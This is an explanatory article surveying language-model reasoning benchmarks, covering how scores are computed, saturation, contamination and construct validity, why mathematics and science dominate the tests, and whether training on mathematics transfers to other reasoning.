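# Reasoning benchmarks beyond mathematics and science: strategic, everyday and intuitive reasoning in language models

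## What a reasoning benchmark measures, and which kinds of reasoning there are

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare how well language models answer questions that take some working out. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the best-known reasoning benchmarks take their problems from mathematics, science and programming. Some researchers object that this leaves out much of what people ordinarily call reasoning, such as outguessing an opponent, planning a series of actions, or drawing obvious conclusions about everyday objects. They have built tests for these kinds of reasoning, but researchers still disagree about whether the tests reveal anything that a mathematics score does not.

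### From a problem to a score

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a popular early benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, meaning that a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Of the benchmarks in the review, 81.3% use exact match, 17.1% use another language model as judge, and 13.0% use human raters. A verifiable answer is one that a program can mark right or wrong without human judgment.

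One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, is to find how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. (The answer is 7, because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1.) Typically the model writes out its working and puts its answer in a box. The grading program checks only the last box, so a lucky guess gets full marks and good working gets none if there is a slip in the final line. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so some models have scored below random guessing.

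Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on Monday and miss it on Tuesday. The standard remedy is Pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct, averaged over repeated attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its model of that name, gives the formula for one question:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

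Here *k* is the number of attempts, and *pᵢ* is 1 if attempt *i* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model tries two questions four times each, and gets the first right three times and the second once. Its Pass@1 is 0.75 on the first question and 0.25 on the second, so its overall score is the average, 50%.

Averaging over repeated runs matters most on small tests. AIME, an American school competition that has become a standard benchmark, has only 30 questions a year, so one question moves the score by 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on AIME and two other mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. A five-point lead from a single run may therefore be luck. More runs reduce the noise. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025)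 reports standard deviations on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points with 16 runs, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

### What can go wrong with a score

Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. They take the best score on a benchmark, *s₁*, and the fifth best, *s₅*, and divide the gap by the noise to be expected on a test of *n* questions:

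$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

On a 400-question test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93%, the index *S* is about 0.93. With scores of 90% and 60%, it falls below 0.01. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. The index measures only how close the top models' scores are, so five models all scoring about 20% would also produce a high value. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation and reserve "saturation" for close scores near the maximum. They also found that keeping test questions secret gave no visible protection against saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

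When a benchmark becomes saturated, developers stop reporting results on it. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report scores on MATH-500 or on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which several leading models had scored above 90%. The paper warns that developers may also drop a test for other reasons, including cost.

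Another problem is contamination, the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which often includes benchmark problems and their solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue from there. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the missing part exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newly released test, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. Mathematical skill does not enable a model to recite the rest of a problem it has never seen, so memorization is by far the most likely explanation. The contamination also affected research. Training Qwen with random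 rewards raised its MATH-500 score, which seemed to be a discovery, but when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

A benchmark can be fresh, large and unsaturated and still have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly and have to rely on a questionnaire to track it. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that people care whether an AI system can do mathematics, and that its score on any particular mathematics test is only evidence of that. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic light. A high AIME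 score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers. If a mathematics test can be a poor measure of mathematical ability, the claim that it measures "reasoning" in general needs much more support.

### How developers train reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. An ordinary model will often write steps when asked, but a reasoning model writes them by default and at length, and it may check its work or abandon an approach halfway. OpenAI released an early example, o1, in September 2024. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines reasoning models as those that excel at complex tasks "like coding and mathematical proofs", so its definition depends partly on subject matter.

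The main training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, named in *Tulu 3* (2024). In its simplest form, a program checks the model's final answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question, then subtracted the group's average reward from each reward and divided by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, ignoring a separate formatting reward. Training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely, without grading the steps in between. During training, the model's Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method works wherever a program can check the result, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games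 that end in a win or a loss.

### Five kinds of reasoning

Mathematical or scientific reasoning derives an answer from definitions, laws and given quantities. The question about 2²⁴ is a typical item.

Strategic reasoning means choosing an action when its result depends on what another agent will do. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) emphasizes predicting what other agents will do and adapting to them. For example, suppose the squares of a noughts-and-crosses board are lettered A to I, row by row from the top left. Alice holds A, B and F, Bob holds E and H, and it is Bob's turn. Bob must play C to stop Alice from completing the top row. TTT-Bench, by Mishra, Liu and colleagues (2025), consists of similar questions, most of them on unfamiliar boards.

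Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. You may move one uncovered block at a time, and you want A on B and B on C. The shortest plan is to put C on the table, B on C, and A on B. Moving B onto C first would achieve half of the goal, but it would leave A under two blocks instead of one.

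Everyday reasoning means drawing the conclusions that ordinary people accept in daily life, which may differ from those of formal logic. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) cites a question about where on a river you could fill an upright cup on a sunny day. The options are a waterfall, a bridge, a valley, a pebble and a mountain. The answer is the waterfall, although logic does not rule out filling the cup from a bucket on the bridge.

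Intuitive reasoning is the most loosely defined of the five labels. An item might be "The car wash is a hundred metres from your house and your car is dirty. Should you walk there or drive?" People see at once that they should drive, because the car has to be there to be washed.

This classification groups reasoning by subject matter, but philosophers have long divided it by the form of the inference, into deduction (following logical rules), induction (generalizing from cases) and abduction (finding the best explanation). Detective work, for example, involves all three.

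The five kinds of reasoning overlap, as chess shows. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* consists of 100 computer-generated positions, each with a single best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. The task is strategic in form because there is an opponent. But in a puzzle with a forced checkmate, the solver doesn't need to know the opponent's character or habits, only to find a move that wins against every legal reply. A patient solver can do this by checking the replies one at a time, which is close to proving a small theorem. The task also fits the definition of planning, and Epoch AI describes the benchmark as plausibly measuring spatial reasoning and planning. A grandmaster may instead find the move by recognizing the pattern.

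The score doesn't show which of these routes a model took. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) counts a puzzle as solved when the model's whole sequence of moves matches the stored solution, the same exact-match rule that GSM8K uses for arithmetic problems. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether models have genuine strategic reasoning or mainly excel at recognizing patterns. They had 13 models play one another in more than 800 games. Full games add a live opponent, but a player who calculates well enough can still do without any insight into that opponent. Rock-paper-scissors is a purer case of strategy, because no move is best until you have some idea of what the other player will do.

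### Two meanings of "intuitive"

The word "intuitive" can describe a task that people find easy, however they do it. *BrainBench* (2026) tests models on 100 brainteasers that it calls trivially easy for humans, and the best of eight leading models scored 80.3%. The word can also describe an answer that someone reaches without deliberate steps. Li and colleagues use it this way when they contrast fast, intuitive "System 1" thinking with slow, deliberate "System 2", a distinction from psychology. A task can be intuitive in one sense but not the other. Most adults find it easy to add up a short shopping bill, but they do it step by step. A chess master can spot a move at a glance even when it is so hard that a beginner would not find it in an hour.

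Arguments for broader testing often confuse two meanings of "intuitive": easy for people, and done quickly without explicit reasoning. Mishra and colleagues observe that young children play simple two-player games without effort, and credit an instinctive grasp of strategy rather than explicit reasoning. That the games are easy for children doesn't show how children play them, so the explanation needs its own evidence. TTT-Bench could not provide that evidence for models, because most of the models could write up to 28,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering. Low scores would show that models fail at something people find easy, but would reveal nothing about their quick judgment. *BrainBench* attributes models' failures to surface heuristics, rules of thumb that work in most contexts. If that is right, models miss questions that people find easy because they rely too much on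 quick judgment.

### The argument for broader tests

Mishra and colleagues put the case for testing beyond mathematics most fully. It comes down to three premises:

1. Current reasoning tests are concentrated on mathematics and science, including programming.
2. Success on those tests does not establish success at other kinds of reasoning.
3. The other kinds can be measured, and they matter.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a deliberately varied benchmark from Google DeepMind, describes existing reasoning tests as predominantly about mathematics and coding. This narrow focus would be harmless if mathematics scores predicted performance on every other kind of reasoning.

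The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that success in mathematics does not carry over to other kinds of reasoning, which has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a high mathematics score does not guarantee competence elsewhere, and a few good counterexamples are enough to prove it. The strong version is that mathematics scores reveal little about other kinds of reasoning, and establishing this requires comparing many models across many tests. There is some reason to doubt the strong version. On *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, in February 2025, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. A single comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on mathematics, but reasoning models clearly had some ability outside their strongest subjects.

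The last premise claims both that some kinds of reasoning are easy to measure and that those kinds matter, and each claim needs its own support. Games and plans are easy to score because a game has a winner and a program can check a plan, but much of everyday judgment has no answer key. Epoch AI concedes that "the broader significance of chess is low" and defends its puzzles as a stand-in for abilities that matter elsewhere. The puzzles' value therefore depends on construct validity, as AIME's does.

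## How far mathematics and science dominate reasoning tests, and why

Whether mathematics and science dominate reasoning tests depends on which tests you count. The most useful count comes from Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*. They went through material that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published about their models by August 2025, listed 52 benchmarks on which the companies had reported results, and sorted them into seven types. Their list breaks down like this:

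| Type of test | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Images, charts and video | 13 | ChartQA (questions about charts) |
| Abilities specific to language models | 13 | SimpleQA (short factual questions) |
| Mathematics | 8 | AIME 2025 |
| General knowledge | 7 | MMLU |
| Programming | 7 | SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | DROP (questions about a paragraph) |
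| Common sense and logic | 1 | HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest next sentence) |

Mathematics and programming account for only 15 of the 52 tests, or 29%, but their share is larger without the two largest groups, which mix reasoning with visual perception, factual recall and instruction following. Of the 26 tests that remain, 15 are mathematics or programming and two are science, so the three subjects make up about two-thirds. The science tests are GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which has grade-school questions.

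Near-duplicates inflate the mathematics row. MATH-500 is a subset of the older MATH set, MGSM is a translation of 250 GSM8K problems into ten languages, and AIME appears in two yearly editions. Deveci and Ataman also observed, from plots rather than a statistical test, that a model's scores on tests of the same type tend to rise and fall together. A reader therefore learns less from eight mathematics scores than from eight scores on unrelated abilities.

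The table is most lopsided in its last row, where HellaSwag, from 2019, is the only test of common sense. None of the seven types is strategy or planning, and none of the 52 benchmarks is a contest against an opponent. According to Deveci and Ataman, the three companies took up no new tests of common sense or reading after 2023, though their own table lists a 2025 reading test, ECLeKTic. Other researchers had published such tests, including PIQA, which covers physical common sense, but the companies did not use them. The survey covers only three developers and leaves out more than two hundred benchmarks that Deveci and Ataman found elsewhere, so it describes what the best-known companies chose to report, not everything researchers have built.

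Academic papers also tend to use "reasoning" to mean mathematics. Hochlehnert and colleagues used mathematics tests to study progress in "language model reasoning", and Wu and colleagues' *Reasoning or Memorization?* centres on MATH-500. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on "scientific reasoning", includes Humanity's Last Exam among its benchmarks and describes it as an expert-level scientific benchmark. By the paper's breakdown, 976 of the exam's 2,158 text-only questions are mathematics.

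### What is in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was designed as the broad successor to MMLU, which is itself broad. According to a breakdown in *The WoW* (2026), a paper on training data, mathematics makes up 7.6% of MMLU's 14,042 questions. Mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science together make up about a quarter, and the rest includes law, economics, history, moral scenarios and clinical medicine.

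The new exam has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam's paper by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, gives the shares: mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4%, the humanities and social sciences together 9%, and a mixed category 9%. The share of mathematics is about five times what it was in the general exam that this one succeeded. The makers acknowledge the tilt toward science and mathematics.

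The dominance of mathematics in reasoning tests is partly deliberate. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) emphasized hard mathematics in *Humanity's Last Exam* to test "deep reasoning skills broadly applicable across multiple academic areas". This assumes that the skills used in hard mathematics transfer to other areas, which the exam itself cannot test.

The rules for submitting a question probably explain the rest of the skew toward mathematics and science. Nearly a thousand experts contributed, drawn by a prize fund of $500,000 and the offer of co-authorship. Each question had to have one short, unambiguous answer that a search engine would not find, and the rules banned open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. Contributors then tried their questions on leading models, and a question went forward only if the models failed it. About 13,000 questions got through from more than 70,000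 attempts, and reviewers cut these down to the final set.

A mathematician can meet all of these conditions by inventing a new problem, but a historian or zoologist who needs a short answer that nobody can look up tends to end up asking about obscure facts. One of the sample questions is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, which is hard mostly because it requires knowing the anatomy.

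HLE-Diamond, a 2026 revision of Humanity's Last Exam, has 500 questions that its makers class as reasoning and 500 that they class as knowledge. Reasoning is now the easier half for the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, found in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but 58% and 50% respectively on knowledge. When the original exam came out in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, though the questions have changed too much for a direct comparison.

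### Why mathematics is so convenient

The most obvious reason that mathematics and science dominate reasoning tests is that a program can check the answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. Artificial Analysis graded the test with a script, and used a language model only as a backup, for example to recognize that 3/2 and 1.5 are the same number. The company's test of office work, AA-Briefcase, requires a model to produce finished documents for a simulated business project. Other language models mark each document against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, then compare pairs of documents for the quality of their analysis and presentation, and a statistical model turns the results into a rating. The company draws its judges from panels of three models, to reduce any bias a judge may have toward its own output or that of related models. This test is more realistic, but it is also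 slower and more expensive, and people can always dispute the grades.

Mathematics also has a huge stock of solved problems, because schools, universities and competitions have been producing them for generations. The MATH collection alone has 12,500 competition problems with worked solutions, and AIME adds 30 new questions every year at no cost to AI researchers. Humanity's Last Exam had to recruit and pay people for its questions, and it has a fifth as many as MATH. Everyday reasoning has no such exam system, so researchers have to write the questions and then check that ordinary people agree on the answers.

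The same kinds of problems can be used for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the script that grades a mathematics test can also compute the reward for a mathematics training set. Developers don't need to cheat by training on the test itself, because thousands of similar problems will do. DeepSeek's large gain on AIME came from this kind of training. Spending on training raises scores this directly for few other abilities.

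Mathematical problems can also become harder almost without limit while the answers stay short. GSM8K has grade-school problems, MATH and AIME have competition problems, and FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, has problems for experts. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) includes 200 undergraduate problems and 45 from doctoral qualifying exams, and it asks for full proofs. In physics, CritPt has 70 research-level questions. Common-sense questions can't be made harder in the same way, because a question that most adults get wrong is by definition a poor test of what ordinary people find obvious. They can be made longer or more intricate, as in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, but at some point they start to test patience and bookkeeping instead of common sense.

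Finally, developers choose which results to publish. Deveci and Ataman found that all three companies dropped tests once their scores were high. They suggest that commercial use also affects the choice, since customers pay for programming and for models that can operate other software. Developers have less commercial reason to report how well a model picks the most likely next sentence.

### How the causes reinforce one another

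These causes reinforce each other. Suppose a company trains a model on problems with checkable answers. The model's AIME score jumps, and the company includes it in the announcement. Rivals train on similar problems and report similar gains. Once the leading models all score close to the maximum, researchers write harder problems in the same format, which everyone already knows how to grade. Companies then target the harder problems, and the same training method suits those too.

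The survey's figures fit this account. Deveci and Ataman counted a benchmark as solved once any model from the three companies had reached 80%, and by that standard 27 of the 52 were solved. Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. Most of the mathematics tests and most of the commonsense tests were solved. The companies moved on from GSM8K and MATH to AIME and then to FrontierMath, but they did not replace HellaSwag with another commonsense test.

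In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing means raising a score through repeated small improvements. Lambert adds that it is expensive, but that researchers understand how to do it much better than how to design a meaningful new test.

Convenience cannot be the whole explanation, though. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test, and a program can mark it as easily as AIME. In chess, engines supply the right moves, archives hold millions of recorded games, a win is a natural reward, and the difficulty goes well beyond any human player. Chess therefore has every technical advantage that mathematics has, yet it is missing from the companies' list. The most likely reason is that developers and their customers think mathematics and programming matter more. Epoch AI's modest claims for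 its own chess puzzles also suggest this.

That preference may be sensible. If skill in mathematics carries over to other work and skill in chess does not, a company has good reason to report mathematics results and ignore chess. But this is a judgment about value, not a technical necessity. No one has measured how much each cause contributes, so any ranking of them is partly guesswork. The chess case does show that a kind of reasoning can be left off the list even when a program can check the answers.

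### Epoch AI's obituary for the old recipe

In May 2026, Epoch AI criticized the format it had helped to build in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* It describes these benchmarks as having four features: the tasks are text only, the answers are easy to grade, a human expert needs a few hours at most, and human experts do better than AI.

The article calls this recipe obsolete because models have caught up with experts on so many short, gradable text problems that it is now hard to find new ones that still separate the best models. GPQA, the main example, lasted unusually long for a benchmark, but the leading models now score too high for it to be of much use. The article proposes giving up at least one ingredient of the recipe and keeping the others.

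Dropping the text-only restriction is the easiest option. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA product, then gave models photographs of them and the instruction manual. For each piece, the model had to find the step in which it is first used. The best models scored about 40%. In informal tests, people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

Another option is to make the tasks much longer. The older way to do this, filling a model's input with a huge amount of text and asking it to keep track of everything, may soon be too easy. Claude Mythos scored 80% on one such test, GraphWalks, while earlier models scored below 40%. Epoch AI is more hopeful about long software projects, such as writing a C compiler as good as those programmers use today, and about long runs of a card game like *Magic: The Gathering*, where a player could learn from one game to the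 next.

The remaining options are to accept outputs that are hard to grade or to set tasks beyond human experts. The article suggests that hard-to-grade outputs be assessed by the judges that professions already have. For example, the official graders of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. For tasks beyond human experts, the article suggests problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program could check, and optimization tasks with no maximum score, such as making numerical software run faster.

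All of this advice is about format, so a benchmark maker could follow it and still test only mathematics. People who argue for broader tests mainly object to the subjects of existing ones, while Epoch AI mainly objects that they are too short, too tidy and too easy. Epoch AI also openly doubts the value of testing common sense. It grants that models still fall for some trick questions, but guesses that these failures matter little in practice, because a model working on a larger task will usually notice its own mistake. The guess may be right, but the article offers no measurements to support it. If it is wrong, a test of everyday judgment would be worth having even if it were short and easy to grade.

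### What the headline tests contain now

The picture from 2025 is already partly out of date, because many of the results that companies and journalists now quote come from agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools instead of answering a single question. The Intelligence Index, a combined score that Artificial Analysis publishes, shows how quickly this changed. In August 2025 the company replaced MATH-500 and AIME 2024 with AIME 2025. In January 2026 it removed AIME 2025, a harder version of MMLU and a programming test, all of which AI companies had long cited in their marketing, as VentureBeat noted at the time. Artificial Analysis gave agent tasks more weight in June, and in September it dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated.

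Version 5, from October 2026, has nine parts. The scores are the best that Artificial Analysis had measured by 27 October.

| Test | Weight | Task | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Multi-week business projects | Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating of 1812 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Office workflows across several apps | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions on long professional documents | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
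| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real software projects | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Programming and system administration | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific research workflows | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research-level physics | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual knowledge, with a penalty for false answers | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 points |
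| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Expert academic questions | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

The index no longer contains a separate mathematics test, though mathematics still appears in other parts, such as 17 of the 70 research workflows. The criticism that the industry ranks its models by competition mathematics applied in 2025 but is now out of date. The company also renamed "Scientific Reasoning" to "Science", so no category name now contains the word "reasoning".

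The new index also follows much of Epoch AI's advice. Models get up to 500 turns on a business task and up to 1,000 steps on a scientific one, and language models do much of the grading. The weight of technical subjects has barely changed. Programming and science each make up a quarter of the index, and HLE-Diamond adds more of both. Office work and factual knowledge account for most of the rest. Office projects surely require some planning and some common sense, but it's impossible to tell from a failed project which was missing. No test in the index pits a model against an opponent or measures everyday inference by itself.

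Reasoning tests still concentrate on mathematics and science, but software and professional work have displaced competition mathematics from its central place. Strategy and everyday reasoning remain marginal, as they were before this change. The index is only one company's selection, but the company chose its parts to reflect how people use AI and evidently did not think games or common sense belonged among them.

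### Mathematics beyond competition problems

Competition problems lost their place in reasoning tests because AI systems have mastered them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are much harder than AIME's, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

School and olympiad problems reveal very little about the best models and are no longer useful for ranking them. When these models all get nearly everything right on a 30-question paper, their ranking is mostly luck. The problems are still useful for small models and for experiments on training methods, where scores still have room to improve. They can also show that a model has got worse.

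Mathematics may well remain a favourite subject for tests, because its answers can sometimes be checked even when no human can find them. In most other fields, someone has to know the answer to set a fair question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, chosen so that a program can tell whether a proposed solution works. Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, makes it possible to check whole proofs as well. Games can also be used to test programs beyond human ability, since two programs stronger than any human can still play each other and produce a winner. Everyday reasoning has no comparable check, because the standard of correctness there is what people accept.

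The ceiling also makes it harder to find out whether mathematics scores predict other abilities. If every leading model gets close to full marks in competition mathematics, those marks cannot explain why one plans better or plays games better than another. The evidence has to come from models whose scores differ more from one another, or from experiments that train a model on mathematics and then test it on something else.

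## Whether training on mathematics improves other reasoning

Researchers can test whether mathematical skill carries over to other reasoning by training a model only on mathematics and then measuring its performance on other tasks. They call any improvement on those tasks transfer.

Most of the experiments compare reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. They often start from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in following instructions.

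### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning on four mathematics tests and two other groups of four tests. The "other reasoning" group has GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (multiple-choice questions about planning) and HEAD-QA (exams for healthcare specialists). The "non-reasoning" group has CoQA (a conversation about a passage), IFEval (following instructions, as checked by a program), HaluEval (spotting invented facts) and MC-TACO (common sense about time). The "non-reasoning" label is debatable for MC-TACO, since knowing that a vacation takes longer than a walk is everyday reasoning.

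To compare models, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each benchmark in a group *g*, they take the gain from the starting model's score *s* to the trained model's score *t* as a fraction of *s*, and average these fractions over the group's *n* benchmarks. They then divide by the same average for mathematics:

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{t_i - s_i}{s_i}, \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

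An index of 50 means that the group improved half as much as mathematics did, in relative terms. A negative index means that the group got worse.

Huan and colleagues give index values for 15 tuned models. On the non-reasoning tests, which cover chat, instructions and facts, all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning had negative values, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six trained with reinforcement learning had positive values. On the other reasoning tests, which cover science, code and planning, 14 of the 15 models had positive values. The paper's main finding, that most models good at mathematics fail to transfer their gains, therefore holds for the non-reasoning tests but not for the other reasoning tests.

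An audit like this cannot isolate the training method, because the models also differ in size, starting point and training data.

### One set of questions, two kinds of training

In a controlled comparison, Huan and colleagues trained three copies of one base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The other two were trained to imitate solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that had reached the correct answer. One imitated long solutions that included the larger model's deliberation, and the other imitated short solutions without it.

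| Score (%) | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning, long solutions | Fine-tuning, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Other reasoning, average | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 44.1 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| Non-reasoning, average | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 | 29.0 |
| MC-TACO (time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |

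Two of these averages differ noticeably from the published ones. For other reasoning, the paper reports 60.0 after reinforcement learning and 45.2 after fine-tuning on short solutions, but the individual scores average 51.0 and 44.1. With the corrected averages, reinforcement learning leads fine-tuning on long solutions by 5.7 points instead of 14.7. The published non-reasoning averages are correct, and the lead there is 32 points.

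The index can be calculated from the same scores. Reinforcement learning raised AIME 2024 from 13.0 to 55.7, AIME 2025 from 9.3 to 38.0, MATH-500 from 60.4 to 87.8 and OlympiadBench from 27.9 to 33.8. The relative gains are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, which average 1.759. On the non-reasoning tests, CoQA rose from 10.0 to 28.2, MC-TACO from 67.7 to 74.0, IFEval from 69.2 to 70.0 and HaluEval from 35.7 to 40.7. Those relative gains average 0.516, and 100 × 0.516 / 1.759 gives the published index of 29.3. The index would be only 4.6 without CoQA, where the base model scored so low that a rise of 18 points is a relative gain of 182%.

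Small denominators distort other results more. The highest index in the experiment, 741.5 for other reasoning, belongs to the model that was trained on short solutions and improved least at mathematics. The index divides by the relative gain in mathematics, which was only 0.18 for this model. The base model also scored only 10.7 on ACPBench, so any decent result on that test counts as a gain of more than 500%.

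For other reasoning, the raw scores are much more reliable than the index. The published indices are 79.6 after reinforcement learning and 68.6 after fine-tuning on long solutions, but recomputing them from the scores gives 83.9 and 85.7, which reverses the order. Without ACPBench, the recomputed indices fall to about 15 and zero.

### Lost ability or the wrong format?

Some of the damage from fine-tuning may not be lost ability. Huan and colleagues also tested Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-14B, which users can run with long reasoning on or off. It averaged 70% on the non-reasoning tests with reasoning off and 29% with it on, a larger difference than the 32-point gap between the two training methods. The model is the same in both modes, so the lower score doesn't reflect lost knowledge. More likely, the long reasoning led to answers that didn't suit graders designed for short answers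 in a set form.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with mathematics problems from the same collection and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. After fine-tuning, both models scored zero on HaluEval, although random guessing should score above zero.

Format can also exaggerate gains. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the base Qwen model scored 54.3% on ACPBench, not 10.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 66.1%, so the gain in planning was 12 points rather than 55. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a base model that scored 13% on MATH-500 largely because it did not put its answers in the required form. Training such a model to use that form will raise its score even if its mathematics does not improve.

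The replication also weakens the claim that reinforcement learning leaves other skills intact. Qwen rose from 14.3% to 33.1% on AIME 2024, but fell from 66.2% to 59.6% on IFEval and from 35.8% to 29.1% on HaluEval. Gemma improved only slightly at mathematics and got worse on GPQA Diamond, ACPBench and MC-TACO, but much better on CoQA. The same questions and method had opposite effects on different models. Qwen's results also varied considerably between studies, as Huan and colleagues had reached 55.7% on AIME 2024 with a similar method.

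### What makes mathematics training transfer

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared a wider range of methods, including continued pretraining, in which a model keeps learning to predict text, now from a large body of mathematical writing. Their general reasoning tests cover logic puzzles, science exams, common sense and, for the later models, programming. The table counts the tests on which each model did better or worse than a comparable model without the mathematics training.

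| Training | Model | Better | Worse | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | DeepSeekMath | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Continued pretraining | Rho-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, science and engineering questions | MAmmoTH2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on short written solutions | Math-CoT | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on short solutions with code | Math-PoT | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on long solutions | LIMO | 6 | 0 | 0 |
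| Fine-tuning on long solutions | s1.1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B-SimpleRL | 3 | 1 | 0 |
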